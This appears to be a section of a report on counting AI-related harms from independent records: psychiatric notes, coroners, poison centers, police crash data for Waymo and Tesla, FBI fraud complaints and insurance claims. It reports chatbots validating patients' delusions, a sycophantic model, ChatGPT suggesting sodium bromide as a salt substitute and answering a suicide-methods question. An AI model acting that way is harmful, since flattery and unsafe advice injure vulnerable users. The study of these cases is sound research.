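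The search returned 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and concluded that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways potentially harmful to their mental health. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidality or self-harm for six and an eating disorder for five. Every other category, including mania, depression, anxiety and obsessions, had fewer than five patients, and the researchers withheld exact numbers to protect privacy. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

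The definition of potential harm covered patients whose delusions were about a chatbot and patients who had asked one about suicide methods, whether or not the conversation had any effect on them. The 38 cases therefore mix signs of distress with harmful outcomes. The researchers also stress that they don't know how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

The number of notes that mention chatbots rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also says the cases found are a small part of the total, because the study could find only what staff had written down.

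Danish surveys suggest how much chatbot use the notes leave out. The notes of 126 patients, 0.23% of the total, mention a chatbot. Statistics Denmark's *Fordobling i andelen der bruger AI ugentligt* (2026) reports that 17% of people aged 16 and over used AI every week in 2024 and 37% in 2025. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 48% of people in Denmark aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey, the highest share in the European Union.

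If the patients used AI weekly at the 2024 rate, about 9,200 of them were weekly users, and the notes mention a chatbot for one patient per 73 weekly users. At the 2025 rate, it would be about one per 160. The gap may be wider, since half of the patients were 27 or younger and young Danes use AI much more than older ones. But some patients had their last appointment in 2022 or 2023, when chatbots were new, and Statistics Denmark also counts image generators and writing aids, both of which would narrow the gap. Correcting for these factors could change the ratio a good deal, but mentions would still be rare.

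The notes probably capture a larger share of harmful chatbot use than of chatbot use in general, so the share of harm they capture could be above 1%. A psychiatrist has much more reason to write down that a chatbot told a patient to stop taking medication than that it suggested a recipe. The Danish data cannot show how large the difference is.

### The Vanderbilt study

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Their keywords included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Of the patients they identified with "AI psychosis", 61% were in their first episode. They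 kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so they would not have counted people whom a chatbot had pushed toward suicide or an eating disorder unless they also had such a diagnosis.

The researchers discarded irrelevant matches, which left 73 patients. They classified 28 as having AI psychosis, which they defined as chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no record of chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as to find recipes. A simple keyword count would have mixed all three groups. Human raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher settled the remaining cases.

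The choice of keywords mattered too. The notes named ChatGPT for 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. The Danish search would have missed any of the other 13 whose notes used only the word "AI". Some of the 15 may not have used OpenAI's product either, since many people call any chatbot ChatGPT.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but clinicians also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot.

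Some of the first-episode patients had already received psychiatric care. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the first-episode patients must have had an earlier hospital stay. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, they called it an amplifier because they judged that it had made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas.

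Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after that release, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in those months. The model could have caused the additional cases, but more people also began to use chatbots during that time, and more clinicians heard about AI psychosis. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish the cause.

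### Why the hospital rates do not confirm OpenAI's

The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712. In their discussion, Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", and quote the company's rates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The share of patients is about a fifth of the share of weekly users. It is closer to the 0.01% rate, but that rate counts messages rather than people, so it can't be used to confirm the share of patients.

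A larger problem is that OpenAI's rate counts signs of illness, while Vanderbilt's counts cases in which a chatbot seems to have made an illness worse. The table also includes the Danish result.

| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |
| Who is counted | Users whose chats show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Patients with a psychosis diagnosis whose notes describe chatbot use that made it worse | Patients whose notes suggest possible harm of any psychiatric kind |
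| Out of whom | Everyone who used ChatGPT | All mental health patients, including those who never used a chatbot | All psychiatric patients, including those who never used a chatbot |
| Period | One week | About 40 months | About 33 months |

Bergson and colleagues also describe their figure as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divide by the number of all mental health patients. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5% would be 0.26%, or 20 times the reported rate.

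The two rates measure very different things, as a rough conversion shows. If three in ten Vanderbilt patients used ChatGPT in a given week, and those users showed signs of psychosis or mania at the average rate OpenAI reports, about 45 of them would show signs every week. The number would probably be higher, because psychiatric patients are more likely than other users to be psychotic. The hospital's notes yielded 28 cases in 40 months. This doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is too high, because the chatbot may not have made most of the people showing signs worse, and the notes may have missed most of those it did. Given these unknowns, the Vanderbilt result would be compatible with an OpenAI rate several times higher or lower.

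The Danish result shows how easily such a match can arise by accident. The 38 patients are 0.0704% of 53,974, which rounds to OpenAI's figure. But the 38 include people with eating disorders, anxiety and other problems that OpenAI's count leaves out. Only 11 had delusions as their main problem and fewer than five had mania, so at most 15 patients, or 0.03%, come close to OpenAI's category. A few more search terms or another six months of notes would have changed the total, and the researchers warn that their results do not measure how common such harm is. Vanderbilt's rate is also five times lower, which anyone citing the Danish match as confirmation would have to explain.

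Both studies are still valuable because they show that clinicians with no tie to a developer have seen patients get worse while using chatbots, and they describe those patients in more detail than chat logs can. But 28 cases over 40 months are too few to show whether a new model reduced harm. More data may come from London. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project to count chatbot mentions in anonymized records and review a set of notes on people with psychosis. The project will face the same problem if staff don't ask about chatbots.

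### Diagnosis codes and emergency departments

Hospitals also summarize each visit in standard diagnosis codes, which are much easier to count than free text. The codes describe the illness but rarely record chatbot use. At Vanderbilt, the patients with AI psychosis had diagnoses such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unspecified psychosis, so a search by code would not have separated them from other patients with those illnesses. The London patient was diagnosed with a substance-induced manic episode. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, so the diagnosis may well be right, but its code would not show that the patient had used a chatbot.

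A US committee considers new diagnosis codes twice a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists 34 items in its *Tentative Agenda March 2026* (2026) and 41 in its *Tentative Agenda September 2026* (2026), and none of them concerns AI or chatbots. Members of the public can propose a code, as CDC's *ICD-10-CM Proposal Process* explains, but the process is slow. CDC set October 2026 and October 2027 as the possible start dates for codes presented in March 2026. On the same schedule, a chatbot code presented in March 2027 could take effect in October 2027 at the earliest, and a full year of data would not exist until the fall of 2028.

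Emergency departments provide much faster data. CDC's *About NSSP* describes a national surveillance program in which they send health departments each patient's chief complaint, diagnosis codes, personal characteristics and location, but not the patient's name. The program is an early warning system for outbreaks and avoidable injuries. A health department could easily search the chief complaints for "ChatGPT", but the record of a man who has hardly slept for a week will probably mention only insomnia or strange behavior. The search might reveal a sudden cluster, but it could not produce a rate, because the count would depend mainly on what the staff happened to type.

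### Poison centers

The best-known poisoning linked to chatbot advice involved a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut down on table salt. Shaw Local's *Patients turning to AI chatbots for medical advice risking dangerous missteps* (2026) reports that ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide as a substitute and that three months later he was in an emergency room with neuropsychiatric symptoms. The physicians who published the case put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5 and got an answer that included bromide and no specific health warning. Their test makes his account more credible but can't show exactly what he read.

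US poison centers take calls at all hours from every state and territory, and RAND (2026) describes their shared database as offering near-real-time surveillance of reported exposures, so lag is a minor problem. Attribution is a larger problem because the records are built around the substance, and a bromide case would be recorded as bromide whether the idea came from a chatbot, a website or a neighbor. A standard question about where the caller got the idea would help.

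Chatbots may also reduce calls to poison control. In Lassen News' *Asking AI ‘Is this dangerous?’ can carry real risks*, Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, warns that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but can't safely evaluate an exposure. A parent may never call if a chatbot wrongly reassures them. If many people failed to call for this reason, recorded poisonings could fall while actual poisonings rose.

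### Coroners and death records

Deaths get a more thorough investigation than most hospital visits, but the results take years to arrive. The main US source is the National Violent Death Reporting System, which combines death certificates, coroners' and medical examiners' records, and police reports. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026) presented the system's 2023 results on October 1, 2026, 33 to 45 months after the deaths. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so those results include nobody who had used that model. Research based on individual records can be even further behind. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide*, from March 2026, analyzed deaths from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

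The system does include short, searchable written accounts of each death. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) used these narratives to identify 12 themes in young people's online lives before their deaths, including interactions with other people and the amount of time spent online. Researchers could use the same method to look for chatbots once the later years are available. It would find only what investigators had discovered, so it would miss conversations on phones they never unlocked.

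Coroners in England and Wales sometimes name the AI product. Patient Safety Learning (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story from March, describes an inquest into the death of a man who had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods. When ChatGPT asked why he wanted to know, he said it was for research. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said he was concerned about the effects of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope.

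A coroner who wants action can send a "prevention of future deaths" report to an organization that could reduce the risk. These reports are public, but *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are not machine-readable and cannot be reliably searched, and tests whether a language model could read them instead. Even a perfect search would miss inquests at which the coroner raised a concern but sent no report. Reports can also take a long time to appear. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a coroner's report to Google about a child's death, came in October 2025, nearly two years after the investigation opened.

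### Asking every patient

Many of these gaps would shrink if clinicians routinely asked about chatbots. A psychotherapy clinic at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, did so for six months, starting in October 2025. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* that 245 of the 812 new patients who answered (30.1%) had consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health. Even if none of the 236 patients who skipped the question had done so, the share would be 23%, about 100 times the share of Danish patients whose notes mention a chatbot for any reason.

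The comparison is imperfect, because the German patients were seeking psychotherapy and answered at a time when more people used chatbots. Still, most of the hundredfold gap probably exists because the German clinic asked its patients about chatbots. The clinic also learned things that a keyword search would rarely find. Of the 197 users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful. This doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot harmed them, but a clinician could follow up with those 82 patients to find out.

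Bergson and colleagues recommend routine assessment of AI use in psychiatric care, and Shah and Morrin suggest that clinicians consider it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, published in September 2026, proposes a structure for asking patients about how and why they use AI, their attachment to it, their grip on reality, any risks, and the effect on their daily lives. To help check a developer's claims, clinicians would also have to record which product the patient used and roughly when, in a form that researchers can count.

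Recorded cases will jump at hospitals that adopt these questions, even if nothing has changed for patients. To measure a trend, researchers would have to compare hospitals that asked the same question throughout, so each hospital should record the date it began asking.

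## Police records and crash reports

A crash between a driverless taxi and another car is much easier to count than a chatbot's effect on a patient. It leaves damage and often a police report, the operator's name is usually on the car, and miles driven are a natural denominator for a crash rate. Automated vehicles therefore show what outside data can do under good conditions, though some key numbers still come from the companies. Police have also begun to count crimes that involve generative AI, which is much harder.

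### Police reports and company reports

American drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash that injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, often $1,000. States compile the police reports into databases that no vehicle company controls. The main weakness of these databases is that they miss many crashes. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

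The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) separately collects reports of certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to submit these reports, mainly so that the agency can find defects and enforce recalls. At first, companies running driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact. A version that took effect in June 2025 set minimum amounts of property damage for reporting, so a drop in reports after that date doesn't by itself mean that the cars became safer.

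NHTSA's order is only partly an outside source, because NHTSA decides what counts and publishes the data, but the company fills in the form. NHTSA can punish omissions. In 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports on a San Francisco crash had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian. That crash had a badly injured victim and was captured on video. An omission in a report on a minor crash would be much harder to discover.

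The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, began with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,450 distinct crashes after removing duplicates, parking-lot incidents and cases where the automation was off. The companies' written accounts are often incomplete. Of 112 crashes where another field on the form recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 had accounts that didn't mention it. Jang also had a language model read the accounts to judge which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang explains that the model picked up the operators' framing, and a human reader might well do the same.

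### From police data to a human benchmark

Waymo's safety page has the most detailed published comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the federal reports and calculates the human crash rate from police records and government estimates of miles driven. That calculation takes several steps, and each can change the result.

The human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Dense neighborhoods have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the government's mileage estimates are annual averages.

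A fleet operator counts its own vehicles that crash, so the rate for human drivers must also count vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the crash rate would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look about 75% worse.

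**Severity.** In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a bump, so Waymo's main comparisons cover crashes with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. Comparisons that include minor crashes are available as downloads. Towing is a less reliable marker of severity for automated cars, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was towed.

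**Unreported crashes.** For injury crashes, Waymo applies NHTSA's estimate that 32% never reach the police. The correction is

corrected human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − share unreported).

Waymo's benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a police-reported rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's own rate is 0.67. The table shows how Waymo's advantage changes with the assumed share of unreported crashes.

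| Share of injury crashes unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% lower |
| 32% (NHTSA's estimate) | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% lower |

The correction matters little here because Waymo's rate is so far below the human rate. For a fleet with 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, the correction would change the result from 17% worse than human drivers to 20% better.

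The 32% is uncertain. It combines police and insurance data with a national phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that a national figure may not fit its cities. Studies elsewhere have found much larger gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research in which about two-thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and in which French police had recorded 37.7% of casualties. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's page attributes two figures to the same NHTSA study, 60% and 69.7% unreported. Correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the human rate by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second, which is a good reason to focus on more serious crashes.

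### Waymo's results and an independent reanalysis

Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not corrected for unreported crashes, so Waymo's advantage on those two measures does not depend on that correction.

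Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes means it had about three, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%, which is still large. Waymo also requests police reports only for crashes it has already marked as serious or fatal. An outside researcher could request the reports for crashes marked as moderate to see whether the police judged any of them to be worse.

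In *Rise of the machines*, an independent analysis at IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the automated total rather than adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total. They read each company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%) of the 736 crashes from mid-2021 to 2024.

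Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure of 82%, although the two analyses cover different periods and use different methods.

The overall result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. Counting all 372 driverless crashes that Waymo reported in this sample would put its rate at about 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would put it 88% lower. The researchers' labels have some support beyond their own judgment, since the federal data record police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

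The results by city show how local police practice can distort a benchmark. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. For injury crashes, the gap was similar in the two cities, at about 81% in Phoenix and 76% in San Francisco. In the San Francisco area, more than half of the police-reported crash involvements were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The most likely explanation is that police in the San Francisco area record a smaller share of minor crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

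The human benchmarks can also differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's page gives 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area and Waymo weighted its figure toward the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the benchmark depend on the company's records of where its cars went.

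Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could get hurt. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference in injury severity between driverless and human crashes. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

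### What still comes from the company

The table shows who supplies the main inputs to these comparisons.

| Input | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Human crashes | Police, through state databases |
| Human miles | State and federal highway agencies |
| Share of human crashes unreported | NHTSA |
| Waymo crashes | Waymo, as the federal order requires |
| Waymo miles, and where its cars drove them | Waymo, voluntarily |

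Mileage is the most important gap. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage. A small error in that figure would not matter much, because Waymo's 68% advantage would disappear only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. But a 10% error could reverse the result for an operator whose crash rate was close to that of human drivers.

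Waymo's employees also did much of the work on the human benchmarks. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who extended the benchmarks to freeways, all worked for Waymo. But they used public data, and anyone can download Waymo's mileage by area and the identifiers of the federal reports it counted. Others can therefore check nearly every step, but not the mileage or whether Waymo reported every crash. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports.

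Jang's method needs no mileage data because it compares types of crashes. In rear-end crashes of some severity, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. The method includes every operator, but it can't show how often a fleet crashes. It could also mislead if automated cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. The IIHS results offer some reassurance about Waymo, because other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, though the margin of error just includes the possibility of no difference.

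### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's main driving product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system. A driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so FSD's crash rate measures how the driver and the software perform together.

Tesla claims that cars using FSD are about ten times safer than human drivers, and in June 2026 US senators asked it for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). The same month, Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026) described a Reuters review of statistics that Tesla had presented to Swedish and Dutch regulators. Independent researchers told Reuters that the figures were misleading. One reason, according to The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026), is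 that Tesla compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features.

Waymo also compares its fleet with everyone on the road. It argues that this is the right way to measure a change from the status quo, and Tesla could make the same argument. The argument is stronger for a taxi service, which replaces trips in all kinds of cars. A Tesla driver deciding whether to turn FSD on needs to know how the same car performs without it. Part of Tesla's advantage over the average vehicle would remain even without FSD, because a new car with automatic emergency braking crashes less than an old one without it.

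In July, Tesla's AI chief said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Police data have no "notable" category, and the distance is short. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, with roughly a one-in-five chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with anything from a very safe system to one no better than an average driver.

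*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by a critic who writes as Motorhead (2026), uses the federal reports to argue that Tesla's safety is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance and an airbag deployment rose 186% off the highway, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. Motorhead finds that crashes grew faster than miles. That is a reason for concern, but the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% to 42%, and city streets are harder to drive on. Neither trend supports the title's claim, which would need a human benchmark for the same roads and crash severity. Motorhead also has to rely on Tesla's own mileage figures.

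Tesla already has data that could settle most of this dispute. If it released FSD miles by city and type of road, along with the federal report number of each crash it counts, outsiders could apply the same steps to Tesla that IIHS applied to Waymo. They would also need the crash rate of comparable Teslas on the same roads with FSD off.

### Crimes that mention AI

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime directly from the public. The center added a label for AI in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of the year's total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total).

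"AI related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment, accounts for $30 million, and romance scams account for $19 million. The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 AI-related complaints, so it leaves out around 8,900 of the total.

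This label misses victims who never knew that a voice or message was synthetic. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where AI-related losses are only about 7% of the total. The label would also apply to someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot", even if the scammer had used no AI. These two errors are hard to separate because fraudsters have good reason to hide their use of AI, but also to advertise AI they don't have.

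A first count can't show a trend either. If AI-related complaints rise in 2026, part of the increase may only reflect greater awareness among victims, as with the psychiatric notes in Denmark.

Some organizations try to correct for unreported fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost of online crime is more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. This correction is much weaker than the one for car crashes. Even if victims report only a seventh of all fraud losses, the share they report for AI-enabled fraud could be quite different, and nobody has measured it separately.

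### Why a fraud total gives no rate for one developer

The FBI's report names no AI product in its pages on AI, although it lists the ten most common types of ransomware, the malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Investigators can often identify ransomware from the files and demands it leaves on the victim's computer, but someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone can't tell which program made it. A scammer may also write the script with one company's chatbot, clone the voice with another's software, and translate both with a model that runs on the scammer's own computer, where no developer keeps a log.

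Calculating a rate for ChatGPT would require guessing its share of the AI-related complaints and how many cases go unreported. If ChatGPT played a part in 1% of the complaints, that would be about 220 cases. If it played a part in half of them, and the true number of cases was seven times the number reported, there would be about 78,000. The second estimate is about 350 times the first, and the FBI's data provide no basis for choosing between them.

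Dividing fraud complaints by the number of users also doesn't estimate how often users misuse the product. Most of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users are not criminals, and the victims of fraud may never have used ChatGPT. A thousand complaints from different victims could come from one gang with a single account or from a thousand separate users, and the share of users who commit fraud would differ by a factor of 1,000. Nor does the ratio show how much harm the product added, since many of these scammers would have defrauded someone without it.

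Police could get much closer to identifying which AI tool was used in a crime by starting with suspects instead of victims. When officers seize a scammer's phone or computer, they may find chat histories, paid subscriptions or model files. If they recorded the product and version in every such case, researchers could see which tools appear most often and check whether the developer had detected the accounts. If a developer claimed to catch most fraudulent accounts but had caught very few in a large sample, the sample would cast doubt on its claim. The sample would cover only criminals the police had found, who are probably less careful than the rest, so the developer's true detection rate could be lower than the sample suggested.

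## Insurance claims

Insurers may have to pay for a loss, so they investigate what happened, who was responsible and how much it cost. Claims data have provided a useful comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. But most insurers can't yet tell which of their claims involve chatbots or AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

### From a loss to a claim

An insurance policy is a contract that sets out which losses the insurer will pay for. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a parked van. The van's owner or the taxi company notifies the taxi company's insurer, and a claims adjuster examines the photos, the repair estimate and the car's recordings. The insurer sets aside a *reserve*, its estimate of what the claim will cost, and revises the amount as evidence comes in. The claim closes when the insurer pays a settlement or court award, or it closes without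 payment.

Complaints are easy to file and often go unchecked. Insurers usually examine claims more closely, because they lose money by paying false ones and can end up in court for refusing valid ones. A payment doesn't prove fault, though, because an insurer may settle a small, doubtful claim to avoid a more expensive lawsuit.

Many losses never become claims. Policyholders have little reason to report a loss smaller than their *deductible*, the part of each loss they have to pay. Large companies often handle losses up to a much higher amount themselves. Policies also have *exclusions*, which are types of loss they do not cover. If an insurer raises deductibles or adds exclusions, claims can fall without any drop in accidents.

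Claims can also take years, and outsiders see few of them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, claims data can take a year or more to influence prices and safety standards. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Insurers also have a strong incentive to find out what happened, but much less incentive to publish it. Many lawsuits are settled out of court, and the paper cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

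### Two injury claims in 25.3 million miles

In 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), compared liability claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Liability claims cover damage or injury that a policyholder causes to others. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the human benchmark came from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven 25.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced 78 property damage claims and 26 bodily injury claims. Waymo's claim rate was 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for bodily injury.

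The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking. Against these cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's advantage over human drivers therefore can't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones, a common criticism of Tesla's figures.

Two is a very small number, so chance could have affected the injury result a good deal. If claims occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the long-run average for a given distance is λ claims, the probability of seeing exactly k is

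e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With two claims observed, the 95% range for λ, meaning the averages reasonably compatible with that count, is 0.24 to 7.2. If λ were 7.2, the chance of seeing two claims or fewer would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.24, the chance of seeing two or more would also be 2.5%. This range is about 1% to 28% of the 26 claims expected at the human rate, so the true reduction is probably between about 72% and 99%.

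The table applies the same method to other counts. The first row uses an earlier Swiss Re study of San Francisco and Phoenix, for which Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in 3.8 million miles. The last row is hypothetical and extends the injury rates from 2024 to the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. Both rows use the human injury rate from the 2024 study.

| Claims | Million miles | Waymo's claims | Claims at the human rate | 95% range for Waymo's average | Reduction |
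|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 3.8 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 to 3.7 | 5% to 100% |
| Injury | 25.3 | 2 | 26 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 72% to 99% |
| Property damage | 25.3 | 9 | 78 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 78% to 95% |
| Injury (hypothetical) | 271.3 | 21 | 279 | 13.0 to 32.1 | 88% to 95% |

A record of no claims over 3.8 million miles is much weaker evidence of a low claim rate than two claims over 25.3 million miles. Developers of new systems often have only a short record with no claims.

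These ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's count. They may be too narrow, because Waymo's cars run the same software and one flaw could cause several crashes. The human benchmark is based on 500,000 claims, so chance hardly affects it, but it could still be wrong because the human drivers may have driven on different streets or at different times of day. It would have to be 3.6 times too high before the range for injury claims included the possibility that Waymo has no advantage, which seems unlikely.

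Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results. Waymo might owe nothing for either, and other people hurt in the same period might still have filed claims. Three late claims would have lowered the reduction from 92% to 81%. A fair comparison needs to allow the same amount of time for people to file claims against Waymo and against human drivers.

### What the claims leave out

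The study uses liability claims as a stand-in for crashes in which the driver was at fault. If another driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo car, the claim goes to that driver's insurer, even if a more careful car could have avoided the crash. The study also leaves out damage to Waymo's own vehicle and injuries for which nobody seeks compensation. But people may be more willing to make a claim when a large company's car hits them than when a neighbor's does, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. Comparisons that use police data count crashes regardless of fault, and they show about 81% to 82% fewer injury crashes. That is within the range from the claims study, and the two methods have mostly different weaknesses.

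A count of claims also doesn't show how expensive they were. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, says insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

The study is only partly independent. Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark, but Waymo supplied its own mileage, took part in the research and announced the results. Hiding a claim would be hard because the injured person also knows about it, but withholding a study with a disappointing result would be much easier. Swiss Re also has a commercial interest in new kinds of insurance, although an insurer that underestimates the risk of driverless cars will charge too little and lose money.

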